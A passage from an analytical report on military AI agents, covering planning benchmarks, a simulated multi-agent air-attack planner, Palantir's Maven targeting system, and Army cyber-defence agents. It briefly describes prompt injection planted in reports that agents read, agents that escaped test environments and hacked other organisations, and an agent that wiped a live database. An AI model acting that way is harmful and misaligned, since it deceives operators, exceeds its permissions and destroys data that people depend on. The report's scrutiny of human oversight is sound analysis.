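The benchmark has no human baseline, so nobody can tell whether a real staff would score above or below 62%. Its creators estimate that a planning team would need a week or more to write one analysis, and they used the experts' time on the marking items instead. The experts also disagreed a good deal. When four trained planners marked the same 190 items, their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, and the AI judge agreed with them about as well as they did with each other. Scale's claim that Thunderforge teams matched their control groups on quality probably rests on similar judgements, which leave considerable room for error.

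Most of the benchmark's creators, including both lead authors, work at Scale AI, which has a planning product. The unflattering results are easier to believe because such a company might be expected to publish flattering ones, but they also suit its argument that a language model alone isn't enough. Although the benchmark can score a multi-step system with tools, the published results cover only single models answering one prompt. A score for Thunderforge on the same ten crises would be far more informative than the 36%.

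### A group of agents in a simulator

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), mostly at Zhengzhou University in China, did test a group of agents, on a much narrower job. Their system, IFPV, plans an air attack on a command centre behind layers of air defences. It receives the commander's intent in ordinary language, together with the positions, weapons and ammunition of both sides. The work then passes through four stages:

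1. **Pathfinder** proposes several routes that avoid the worst of the defences.
2. **Analyst** quickly simulates each route and estimates the chance of success, the losses and the time.
3. **Planner** turns the routes and estimates into timed actions for every aircraft, such as when a fighter should attack a missile battery so that a bomber can get past.
4. **Validator**, a set of fixed rules, checks the plan for impossible actions and sends any errors back to Planner for repair.

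The baseline was one language model writing the whole plan in a single step. Its plans succeeded 72% of the time, while the group's succeeded 86% of the time, a relative gain of 19.4%. Average losses fell from 2.28 aircraft to 1.33.

Without Pathfinder, the remaining agents succeeded 65% of the time, less often than the single model. The division of labour seems to have mattered more than the number of agents.

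The 19.4% also came from a test against a simple opponent, which the researchers call "No_Brain". They built a tougher one by training a model on simulator records to predict where the aircraft were going, so that the opponent could shift its defences. Against that opponent, the group's plans still did best, succeeding 61% of the time, compared with 49% for plans from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the next best.

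The simulator itself is a flat map on which a fight lasts at most 20 seconds. Its rule for whether a shot hits is:

*p = p₀ × [α + β(1 − d/R)]*

Here *p₀* is the weapon's basic chance of hitting, *d* is the distance to the target, *R* is the weapon's maximum range, and *α* and *β* are constants that add up to 1. At maximum range the chance falls to *αp₀*, and beyond it to zero. The rule is sensible for comparing two planning programs, but it leaves out altitude, weather, jamming and the crew, which also affect a real missile's chances.

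Planning in a real headquarters is harder than planning in the simulator. IFPV starts with a clear goal and the exact location of every enemy weapon, whereas a real staff spends much of its effort working out what the goal requires and which reports to believe. In MA-Bench, models met only 42% of the requirements about the mission's tasks and 49% of those about known facts. The simulated attack also leaves out allies, lawyers, fuel shortages and subordinate commanders who misunderstand orders. Running each plan 100 times averages out the luck of individual shots, but it doesn't correct a wrong assumption shared by all the runs.

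The same limit applies to the simulators behind Thunderforge, although they model far more of the world. If planners wrongly assume that a friendly country will open its airfields, a thousand overnight runs will produce precise results for a scenario that won't occur.

Simulation was still useful in one comparison, in which a language model and human experts ranked seven of the group's plans on paper before the researchers ran them all in a simulator. The language model gave fourth place to a plan that suffered severe losses in the simulation and finished sixth. The experts had ranked that plan sixth, and their ranking differed from the simulator's only in the order of the top two. Seven plans is a tiny sample, but the result suggests that a language model should not be the only judge of a plan and that experienced people are still good judges.

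### The planners' case and its problems

Richard Farnell and Kira Coffey, two national security fellows at Harvard, argued for planning agents in *AI's New Frontier in War Planning* (2024), an essay published by the university's Belfer Center five months before Thunderforge. They argue that agents could consider more factors than a human staff and so produce more thorough and objective courses of action. Agents could also predict fuel and munitions shortages, and keep the enemy's point of view in discussion when officers under stress fall back on their own habits. Once the commander has chosen a course of action, agents could write and send the orders, saving "hundreds of man-hours" in each cycle. Citing competition, they also consider it riskier for the United States to adopt the technology late than to adopt it with flaws.

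The time saved on orders is the most convincing part, although the hours are an estimate. Writing orders mostly means restating decisions the commander has already made, and staff can check a draft against the chosen plan. Scale also says AI handles the paperwork "with ease", so it aims Thunderforge at steps that need more expertise, such as developing courses of action. There is less evidence that language models do those steps well.

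It also makes sense to have an agent look for weaknesses in the staff's own plan. The staff is no worse off if the agent misses one, provided that officers keep looking themselves, and they can dismiss a silly objection in a minute.

Objectivity is a weaker argument for using agents. An agent has no boss to please, which removes one source of bad advice, but it makes other mistakes. In MA-Bench, models fell into 44% of the traps about known facts, often by treating uncertain information as settled. Commands that use the same model will probably share its blind spots, and groupthink could spread among headquarters that used to disagree.

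Speed can make it harder to catch bad plans. Scale warns that an enemy could defeat its kind of system by planting instructions in reports that agents read, so that they produce "plausible-but-wrong" courses of action that people approve in a hurry. It also warns that a convincing explanation can hide an error. Maj. Gen. Denise McPhail, who commands the Army's network technology command, told a symposium in May 2026 that critical thinking remains a human job and that soldiers can't be "over-reliant" on AI, according to EIN Presswire's *LANPAC 2026*. Her advice is sound but hard to follow when the tool is meant to help staff finish sooner.

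A staff also learns by planning. Officers who have spent a week arguing over the documents know why the plan avoids a certain port, and they need that knowledge when the plan goes wrong. They may need it most when the network is down, and Farnell and Coffey concede that nobody yet knows how well agents would cope with contested communications. To measure part of what a staff fails to learn when agents do the planning, testers could give two teams the same crisis, one with agents and one without, then take the agents away and change the situation.

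A cautious headquarters could have its officers write their own mission analysis first and then ask an agent what they missed. Anything the agent added would help, and its omissions would do little harm. But the staff would save hardly any time on that step, and Scale is selling its agents as a way to save time.

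## Agents in targeting and battle management

Thunderforge is still a prototype, but the Maven Smart System has been used in a war. Maven, built by the American data company Palantir, is the US military's main software for finding targets and organising strikes on them. It covers the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Much of it is ordinary software for combining data, though people often describe it as AI that picks targets, and its language models were added late.

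Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to label objects in drone video. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project. Special operators in Somalia, among the first users, found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found it helpful at times, although more than half of its detections were wrong. The breakthrough came in 2022, when the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find possible Russian targets and sent Ukraine their locations, as many as 267 in one day.

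Every combatant command now uses the Maven Smart System, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that in March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make it a program of record, with a lasting place in the budget, by the end of September. The system had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 in September, according to James Mazol, quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

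Many of those people probably do no targeting work. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its units in October and has already replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application.

### From data to strike

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the fullest public account of the system, based partly on unpublished Palantir documents. Together with a few other sources, it allows a rough breakdown into seven steps:

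1. **Data in.** Software gathers satellite images, drone video, radar tracks, intercepted signals and written reports, and puts them on one map. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A language model can summarise the written reports. Analysts decide what to look at.
2. **Detection.** Computer-vision models, which engineers train on labelled images, draw yellow boxes around possible targets. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. A language model can look for patterns across thousands of detections. An analyst checks the labels.
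3. **Target nomination.** A user selects a detection and treats it as a target. Language models may also propose some. Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, which relays the Washington Post, reports that Maven and Anthropic's model Claude suggested hundreds of targets in the Iran war and gave their locations.
4. **Pairing with a weapon.** A tool named the AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes which aircraft or other weapon should attack, and with which munition. The user compares the candidates by time to strike, distance and fuel, then picks one. CSIS describes this tool as a recommendation algorithm and gives language models no part in it.
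5. **Course of action.** A language model can draft alternatives, for example to wait for a second drone pass or to strike at once. The staff and commander choose.
6. **Tasking.** The user orders the strike from the same screen. CSIS describes the order as the user's act and mentions no language model here either.
7. **Assessment.** Software shows live video or new images of the place, and people judge the damage.

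The language models therefore read, suggest and draft, which is advisory presence, but a click in step 6 sends a real order through the platform around them. Palantir also sells tools that could narrow this gap between advising and acting. Maven Agent Studio lets users build assistants with their own information and tools, and Maven Logic lets them build functions on top of a language model without writing code. In examples Palantir published in March 2026, agents read detections from outside AI systems and from drone sensors, and recommended next steps.

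A 2023 Palantir demonstration went a little further. An analyst in an invented scenario asked an assistant about the battlefield, received courses of action, and used the same interface to carry out parts of the plan. Giving an agent the tool that orders a strike, the most dangerous step in the chain, would presumably take a change of permissions by an administrator and very little new software. But public accounts of Maven describe a person at that step, and Newsmax reports that Palantir says people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

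The checking can be quick. One officer described to Manson rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery, claimed at a Palantir event that Maven can produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Twenty people checking that many would have 72 seconds for each if they did nothing else, so it is unclear how much control their approval gives them.

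### The hand-offs that disappeared

Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said in March 2026 that before Maven, targeting work took "about eight or nine systems", with people moving detections from one to the next. An analyst might find a vehicle in a drone feed, copy its position into a second system, check for friendly forces in a third and look for an available aircraft in a fourth. Some information arrived as printouts from terminals in different places.

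Maven removed the copying between systems. A detection appears on the map automatically, along with the friendly units and civilian areas around it, and the chosen target goes straight into the weapon comparison. The user then sends the order and watches the result on the same platform. People still make the decisions between these steps, or at least click through them.

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, estimated that people once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the gathering, the same people could do 33 times as much analysis in the same time without any AI model. His percentages are surely rounded for effect, but they suggest that ordinary data integration accounts for a good deal of what officials credit to AI. An anonymous NGA official, however, told Manson that computer vision made targeting ten times faster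 and that language models added a further fivefold gain. That estimate would make AI's contribution very large, but CSIS, which repeats it, gives no measurement to support it.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reached a conclusion closer to Cukor's. It studied two other jobs, resupplying artillery units with ammunition and planning each day's air missions over a 72-hour cycle, and judged that AI tools could speed up both. The main obstacle was access to the data, much of which is in slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep for themselves.

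Another hand-off may no longer involve a human. Whitworth said in March that by June 2026 Maven would start sending commands intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated", and that "no human hands" would take part in sending it out. The remark comes from a Tom's Hardware article reposted on the discussion site SoylentNews. He was describing one template for intelligence reports, which don't order strikes. But if the plan went ahead, a wrong detection could reach a headquarters before any analyst had looked at it.

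### What the Iran figures measure

The United States used Maven throughout Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 air campaign against Iran. The totals come from different people:

| Period | Targets struck | Who gave the figure | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | CSIS, with no official named | 1,000 |
| First 96 hours | More than 2,000 | Pentagon officials, in Terrill | 500 |
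| 38 days | 13,000 | Cameron Stanley | 342 |

After the first day the pace dropped by about two thirds. The 96-hour figure leaves roughly 1,000 targets for days two to four, or a little over 330 a day, close to the average for the whole campaign. Air forces plan the opening of a war in advance, so the first day's total probably depended mostly on how long the planners had and how many aircraft and missiles were ready. Maven may have helped to build the target list, but the total isn't enough to conclude that it found targets at that speed. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven but doesn't explain how it arrived at the old limit.

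Stanley's figure of 13,000 has a similar weakness. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that he told a conference the operation "leveraged" Maven across the battle space, and he repeated the number to Congress and again in September. The figure counts every target American forces struck, whether a person or a model found it. A missile factory whose address an analyst already knew and entered in Maven would count the same as a launcher that a vision model had spotted.

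To work out the AI's share of the targets, an outsider would need to know how many began as machine detections or model suggestions, and how many of those the analysts rejected. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense even specific examples. The closest available figure is The Washington Post's "hundreds" of suggested targets, but the period it covers is unclear. Maven and Claude suggested fewer than 8% of the targets if it covers the whole campaign, but may have suggested most of that day's targets if it covers only the first day.

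On its busiest day in 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps passed 267 locations to Ukraine, not far below the Iran average of 342. The comparison is rough because passing on a location is much easier than striking it. But it suggests that Maven could find hundreds of targets a day two years before Palantir announced, in November 2024, that it would bring Claude to classified networks.

A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that token use had at one point reached about 20 billion a day, although a line above the article makes this sound like the daily norm. The spokesperson also said that peak daily use had risen by 4,425%, to about 45 times its earlier level. The number of Maven users only doubled between January and September, so most of the rise must have come from heavier use by each person or from automated work.

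That is evidence that the military relied on language models during the war, but not evidence about targets, because token counts include text processed for any purpose. Pentagon officials also say Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. At around 700 tokens a page, reading each page once would use about 4 billion tokens, and agents that resend their whole history at every step could quickly use the rest of the total.

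The claim that 20 people now do the work of 2,000 comes from the 18th Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024. An assessment of the exercises, quoted by CSIS, found that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people could match the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSET also presents this comparison as a demonstration. Neither CSIS nor CSET is describing the Iran war.

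Nobody was shooting at the data links during the exercises, as they would in a war. Twenty years of improvements in sensors and networks also separate the two cells, and the 20 may not include the engineers and analysts elsewhere who kept the data flowing. The timing matters most for judging agents, because the exercises took place largely before Claude reached classified networks. Any staff savings therefore came mainly from the map, the combined data and the vision models. CSIS reports that Maven has improved a great deal since, and a newer test might well favour language models, but nobody has published one.

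In his *Written Statement for the Record* to Congress, Stanley (2026) claimed that Maven and a companion data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". A page later he wrote that Central Command had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting "from weeks to hours". These figures must measure different things. A search takes seconds, but the whole process still takes hours, probably because people have to agree on what to hit, with what, and whether it is lawful.

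Faster processing also doesn't correct bad information. On the first day of the campaign, a strike killed at least 175 people at a school next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, reportedly because the intelligence was out of date. Breaking Defense does not link the strike to Maven, and notes that such errors also happened before AI. The fuel officer's problem from the start was the same kind of error, a table that had been correct the day before. A system that ranks weapons in seconds will do so just as quickly when the target's address is out of date. Stanley responds that people and machines should check each other, and that machines alone make mistakes too. That works when the person has a source of information the machine lacks, which is less likely once everyone looks at the same screen.

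### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced a project that would put agents at the centre of targeting and battle management. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The CDAO leads the project with Pacific Command, Southern Command and European Command. The two contractors are Palantir and Lumbra, a small newcomer that is led by military and intelligence veterans and makes software that coordinates AI systems. The project is one of seven in the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026.

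In the network, new data would start the agents, which would work "continuously". In Maven as CSIS describes it, a person opens the map and selects something. Suppose that at three in the morning an intercepted radio message mentions a launcher. An agent reads it, searches recent satellite detections nearby, finds a likely match, uses the weapon recommender to identify what is in range and places three options in the duty officer's queue. The officer wakes up to options that nobody requested and that are already slightly old.

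The agent in that example only reads and drafts, unless its search can send a drone to take another look, which would give it operational access. The announcement doesn't specify whether it can. It does say that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and Stanley added that human judgment stays at the centre of every targeting decision.

The Pentagon's other descriptions are broader. The CDAO website gives the project's range as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". "Execution" seems to go beyond presenting options, though it may only mean helping people who carry out strikes. MeriTalk reports that the first uses will be military decision-making and predictive targeting, and that the network should let units share agents through one system instead of building their own. MeriTalk also describes people in "supervisory roles", which could mean approving every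 step or only watching.

Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company Infosys, raises a theoretical objection, which Defense One reported alongside the announcement. A language model does a limited amount of computing for each token it produces. Sikka argues that when a problem needs more computing than that, however the question is phrased, the model can only produce something that looks like an answer. Finding the best match between 300 targets and 80 aircraft, given fuel, timing and air defences, is plausibly such a problem.

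Sikka's argument is sound for a model working alone, but an agent can get around much of it by calling ordinary software for the hard calculations, such as Maven's existing weapon recommender. The agent must still call the right tool, enter the right numbers and report the result faithfully, and Sikka's mathematics can't establish whether it will. Illia Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs, told Defense One that he had watched agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He also worried about agents that are confident and wrong, and mentioned a company whose agent had wiped a live database.

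There is little public information about what has been fielded. According to the June announcement, the capability "utilizes" agents but "will be subject to" testing during development and fielding. There appears to have been no later announcement that a command is using the network in operations. Harper's report of Stanley and Mazol's remarks on targeting at a September conference covered only Maven. In May, Stanley testified about related work, including an "Agentic Warfighting" initiative that his office was still developing with European Command. The safest reading is that Agent Network is a launched project with contractors and partners, and that the commands may be trying out parts of it.

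### NATO's Maven

NATO bought its own version of Maven from Palantir in the spring of 2025, and its staff began training on it that August. The system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). NATO's communications agency confirmed that it met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements, and the alliance's security accreditation board cleared it for exercises and real missions on NATO's classified network.

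Rozouvan, in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, leaves out the word "technical", which matters because the milestone means that the software does what NATO ordered and that staff may use it for secret work. It does not show whether headquarters rely on the system. NATO presents the milestone as clearing the way for further use at all the headquarters under Allied Command Operations.

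NATO's version works with models from the French company Mistral AI and the American company Meta, and NATO plans to add others. The American version depended on Claude when the Iran war began. In the contract dispute that also kept Claude off GenAI.mil, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor and that connecting another to classified systems takes a lot of work. A system that can switch models is less exposed to such disputes, though a different model may interpret the same reports differently.

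The known uses of NATO's Maven are more modest than the American ones. In the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026, it automated event scripting and the opposing force's responses, which helps the people who run exercises more than those who choose targets. Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs the project, said his team had connected 15 systems in under a year, according to *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*, from the military communications association AFCEA. Staff had built almost 50 applications on the platform, and he expected hundreds of builders by the end of the year.

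David's larger aim is a "multinational sensor-shooter kill chain", in which, for example, a Finnish radar could find a target for a German battery. That requires every country to share its data and trust the others' detections, which is harder than building the software.

### Arcadia

France would rather not depend on Palantir, so it began developing its own alternative, Arcadia, in 2025. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French Army staff, calls it "our response to Maven" in Defense News' *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (2026). Mistral AI, Thales, Airbus and Safran.AI are helping to develop it.

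Boursorama's *IA de défense* describes defence AI in three layers. The bottom layer is a cloud of large data centres in France, plus small servers that fit in a command post, ship or vehicle. The middle layer is Artemis IA, a platform that French military intelligence has used since 2023 to combine satellite images, intercepts and maps. The top layer consists of applications, including targeting.

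Arcadia differs from Maven mainly in its use of small servers. Justel criticises Maven for relying on a distant central cloud, whereas Arcadia would link command posts directly, so that a post that loses its connection can keep working with the data it holds. This is a serious advantage against an enemy who jams radio links, but two posts that lose contact with each other will soon have different maps, and one may list as intact a target that the other has already destroyed.

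The French Army has also developed Berthier, a language model for staff officers. Justel says officers use it to summarise information, retrieve operational data and help draft courses of action, while commanders decide. Its advisory role is similar to that of the language models in Maven.

Justel claims that Maven has not built in NATO's Federated Mission Networking standards, the common rules that let allied systems exchange information. Palantir replied that it complies with the principles and is working towards certification, which implies that it was not yet certified in June. Justel also said that NATO's Maven certainly doesn't perform as well as the American one. He was promoting a competitor at the time, but the two versions have different databases and functions, so the results from Iran don't apply to NATO's version.

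Control of the data is harder to settle. Jérôme Bordelles, a retired French general, argues that an American law, the Cloud Act, lets the US government demand any data that customers put into systems like Palantir's. David counters that NATO owns its Maven and keeps the data on its own servers in its own data centres. Both could be right, because such demands depend more on what an American company controls than on where the servers are. *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, from internal notes seen by Politico, that German officials fear Arcadia would replace an American dependency with a French one.

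For now Arcadia is far behind Maven. French forces have tried it in exercises in Romania and France, and planned to take it to a NATO exercise in Poland in June. The defence ministry showed it to the press on 29 September, but it will not enter service before the end of 2027, according to *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »* (Lausson, 2026). It will start with messaging and file sharing and add logistics and targeting later, by which time Maven will have had several more years of users and data.

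Countries that already have Maven could still add Arcadia if the two systems can exchange information. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer who heads NATO's transformation command, said he had fought "a battle" with Palantir to make it prove that Maven is open to other companies' systems. He set the first joint test for 27 October 2026, at an exercise in Latvia.

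## Defensive cyber agents on military networks

In Maven, language models make suggestions and people act on them. On its own computer networks, the US military wants agents to take some actions themselves, because an intruder can do a lot of damage in the time an analyst takes to read an alert. The Army already uses agents on live networks under supervision, and in October 2026 it picked two companies to pilot a system that would cut off suspicious computers by itself.

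### Cyber Command's programme and budget

CYBERCOM's AI programme began with the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2023, in which Congress required the command to develop a five-year AI roadmap. In 2024 the command set up an AI task force in the Cyber National Mission Force, which defends the country against foreign hackers. Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny became chief of AI, a new one-star post, in November 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations*. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), Novotny says he wants operators to be able to swap one company's model for another, even an open-source Chinese one.

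The "AI for Cyber Operations" budget line rises steeply and then falls:

| Fiscal year | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $5 million | First dedicated request |
| 2027 | $138 million | Requested |
| 2028 | $124 million | Projected |
| 2029 | $50 million | Projected |
| 2030 | $47 million | Projected |

The 2027 money would copy the AI task force across the whole command, give staff access to language models at several levels of secrecy, and add AI to cyber training. Much of that is a one-time cost, which may explain why funding falls later. But agents cost money every time they run, so a successful programme would probably need more than $47 million in 2030.

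It is unclear whether Congress has funded the $138 million request for 2027. General Joshua Rudd, who commands CYBERCOM, told senators that Congress had already made a "significant and strategic investment" in the command's AI (Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*). He was talking about past money, and $5 million hardly fits that description, so the command may have received more by another route. RealClearDefense's *Beware the Rise of the 'Pentagon-Silicon Complex'*, a digest of commentary from the autumn of 2026, included a complaint that lawmakers were struggling to advance 2027 legislation that would support AI. The fiscal year began on 1 October, and when Congress is late it usually passes a stopgap that holds programmes near the previous year's level.

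Even in full, it would be about 3.5% of the nearly $4 billion that Rudd says CYBERCOM controls. For defence, it would pay for faster malware analysis, automated intelligence processing and standardised reports, all of which mainly help analysts. Rudd said many of the command's AI pilots were "having operational impacts today", but did not name any. Novotny told Axios that the command was testing different levels of human oversight but "would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool".

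ARCYBER, the Army's part of CYBERCOM, has similar aids for its analysts. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026) describes NimbusAI and GuardianGPT, which let soldiers query the Army's network data in ordinary language and turn the results into briefings. A soldier still decides how to respond to a threat. ARCYBER's newer agents work directly on the network.

### How Task Force Lexington trains an agent

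Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who commands ARCYBER, revealed Task Force Lexington on 19 August 2026. He had set it up in April with eight to ten soldiers and civilians, and within about 45 days it had trained agents that imitated human workflows, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026). The task force builds the agents and their harnesses, and takes requests from the rest of the command for anything from a situation report to an agent that hunts for intruders.

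Eubank said it had "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models, the most capable ones on the market, because of the cost of tokens and the lack of AI governance. His caution is understandable, since several AI companies had recently disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. The Army's agents therefore probably run on weaker models, and the leading models' test scores are probably a poor guide to how well they perform.

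Eubank's accounts to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026) and to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) give this cycle:

1. The task force assigns an agent a work role that people already fill, such as data engineer or host analyst (someone who examines individual computers for signs of an intruder). The agent gets a job qualification record, as a new human operator would.
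2. It trains the agent for that role, to the same standard as a person.
3. The agent practises in a sandbox.
4. The agent moves onto the Army's part of the DODIN, with a human watching.
5. People check its work. When it makes a mistake, they teach it the right way and it "retrains itself".
6. If it does well, the command lets it do more.

Eubank did not explain what "training" involves. It could mean adjusting the model itself, which takes many examples and computing time, or rewriting the agent's instructions and adding a worked example. The second is much quicker and probably happens most often. But an agent may ignore a written instruction, and a correction to one agent reaches the others only if someone copies it.

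Treating an agent like a new recruit gives administrators a rough idea of what access it needs, because a work role comes with a list of what the person needs to see and do. A host analyst, for example, needs to read logs but seldom needs to change a firewall.

The comparison with a trainee is weaker as a test of competence. A trainee who can do ten listed tasks can usually cope with a similar eleventh, because doing the ten draws on a much broader understanding. An agent that passes the same ten may fail on the eleventh in a way no trainee would. It also works much faster, so it can repeat the mistake many times before anyone notices.

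### What the agents do on the network

In August Eubank said ARCYBER had 17 agentic mission elements. A mission element is normally a part of a cyber team that takes on one mission. According to DefenseScoop, these elements and "cyber protection mission elements" search the DODIN every day. AFCEA's slightly different wording suggests that the protection elements are additional to the 17. Neither says how many agents an element contains or how many people work with it.

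An agent hunting for an intruder mostly reads logs, looking for odd logins or programs that contact unfamiliar servers, and reports what it finds. Agents that can only do this have advisory presence, however many there are. Any that can also stop a program or lock an account have operational access, but the count of 17 does not show whether any of them can.

The AI version of a Cyber Protection Team is at an earlier stage. In October Eubank said the task force had "mapped out" an entire team of agents, including network analysts and analytic support. The task force had built the agents for these roles and was training them in a sandbox, and some agents were working on the Army's network. Eubank did not claim that a complete agent team was defending a live network. The task force has begun sharing its tools with the Defense Cyber Defense Command, which protects the DODIN as a whole.

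Riley Ceder of Military Times reported that Eubank told an Army conference in October that an agent could finish in two days work that had taken an analytic support officer six months. Six months is about 125 working days, so the agent would be roughly 60 times as fast. The reported saving in the 101st Airborne Division's cyber workflow, from 100 hours to 15, is less than sevenfold. Eubank did not describe the work or say whether the two days included checking it. A search through old logs could plausibly show a gain that large, since a program can read in minutes files that a person would spend months opening, but an investigation that depends on phoning the owner of an unfamiliar server could not.

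### "In the loop", for now

Eubank told the same conference that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop". He described writing guardrails from what human operators had learned, then asked, "how do we incrementally reduce the guardrails over time?"

The two statements are consistent if human approval is a form of probation, in which every agent starts under supervision and people remove some of it as the agent proves reliable. Ceder reports that a governance board within ARCYBER decides which tasks an agent may continue without human intervention. Under this arrangement, each agent starts with a human in the loop, but ARCYBER has not promised to keep one there. Novotny's "never" is harder to reconcile with this arrangement, unless he would accept a person who watches and can intervene.

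It is also unclear how closely humans supervise the agents now. Eubank said every machine team "checks in with the human team daily", according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), and in August he said humans were "in and on the loop". A daily check happens after most of the work is done, so it is not the same as approving each action in advance. If an agent does six months of analysis in two days, the person checking it has three months of work to review each day and will have to sample it. Sampling is reasonable for an agent that only reads logs, because a missed clue does no more harm than it would have done before, but it would be a poor safeguard for an agent that could disconnect computers.

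The board also needs to know how much a good record proves. Eubank said in October that none of ARCYBER's agents "have strayed to this point". If an agent has probability *p* of making a serious error on each action, and the actions are independent, its chance of completing *n* actions without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once *p* is more than about 3/*n*. After 3,000 actions without a serious error, the board could therefore be fairly confident that the agent makes fewer than one per 1,000 actions. But at 10,000 actions a day, it could still average up to ten serious errors daily.

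The calculation also assumes that future activity on the network will resemble past activity, but attackers try to do things the agent hasn't seen. ARCYBER has an agentic red team, which plays the attacker, and a record against that team would be stronger evidence than the same record from days with little hostile activity. Eubank hasn't said what record the board requires.

The board could loosen the guardrails one action at a time instead of one agent at a time. An agent could be allowed to search logs freely and block an outside address for ten minutes, but not to change a router. Eubank's description fits this approach, since he said that for each task, the task force asks whether the agent may do it alone or "is it still something a human should check?" He acknowledged the difficulty in remarks quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*,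 asking, "Are we as humans ready to let the agent actually take action?"

### The exercise in April

On 27 April 2026 the U.S. Army brought 14 senior executives from companies including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to the Pentagon for a half-day tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an invented crisis. In the scenario, set during a future Indo-Pacific crisis, an enemy used AI to launch continuous attacks that adapted faster than the Army's human defenders could respond. According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), the executives had to work out how to develop agents to improve the defence and how to overcome the weaknesses of a patchwork of old and new networks. They also examined policies that might slow the adoption of AI.

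The scenario is a strong argument for autonomy. If attacks come by the thousand and each changes within seconds, a defence that needs a person to approve every response will lose. But people can do a lot in advance, such as closing unused connections, deciding which systems to protect first, and agreeing on what agents may do without approval once an attack begins.

The exercise does not appear to have produced such an agreement. Eubank said afterwards that commanders should "leverage AI to do the things that it should be doing at speed", but that leaves open what those things are. He left with 19 items to work on, none of which was a particular product. A crisis is a bad time to settle the question, because the pressure to remove human approval is greatest when wrongly disconnecting a headquarters would do the most harm.

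Eubank told reporters that agentic AI he had expected in 12 to 18 months had already arrived, and that the Army was only beginning to work out how to defend its own AI, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026).

The Army hoped to pilot promising tools within 30 to 90 days. Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Army secretary, narrowed about 20 ideas to three: agents that respond to attacks, agents that deceive attackers, and agents that test the security of the Army and its suppliers. The first became Project Griffin. The Army published its solicitation in August and announced the winners a little over two months later, in late October, six months after the exercise. That is fast for military buying, but choosing the winners only starts the pilot.

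### Project Griffin

The Army already has software that finds suspicious activity. Panoptic Junction, which dates from the Biden administration, automatically directs monitoring tools towards areas that deserve attention. The prototype detected 87% of malicious activity, according to the U.S. Army's *Forging the Future*, and in October 2026 Pugh put the system's success rate at roughly 90%. Pugh wants a system that also acts on what it finds.

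Griffin's planned system is the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON. Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* reproduces much of the Army's request, and DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) adds detail on the controls. IRON would work roughly like this:

1. It takes in security alerts from the Army's sensors.
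2. It examines the context and tries to separate real threats from false alarms.
3. If the evidence passes a threshold that administrators have set, it sends a command to a security tool already on the network, such as Microsoft Defender.
4. The tool isolates the computer, blocks the traffic for a time or patches the weakness. The Army listed seven such functions for now.
5. IRON records every action in a service ticket, so that people can review it.

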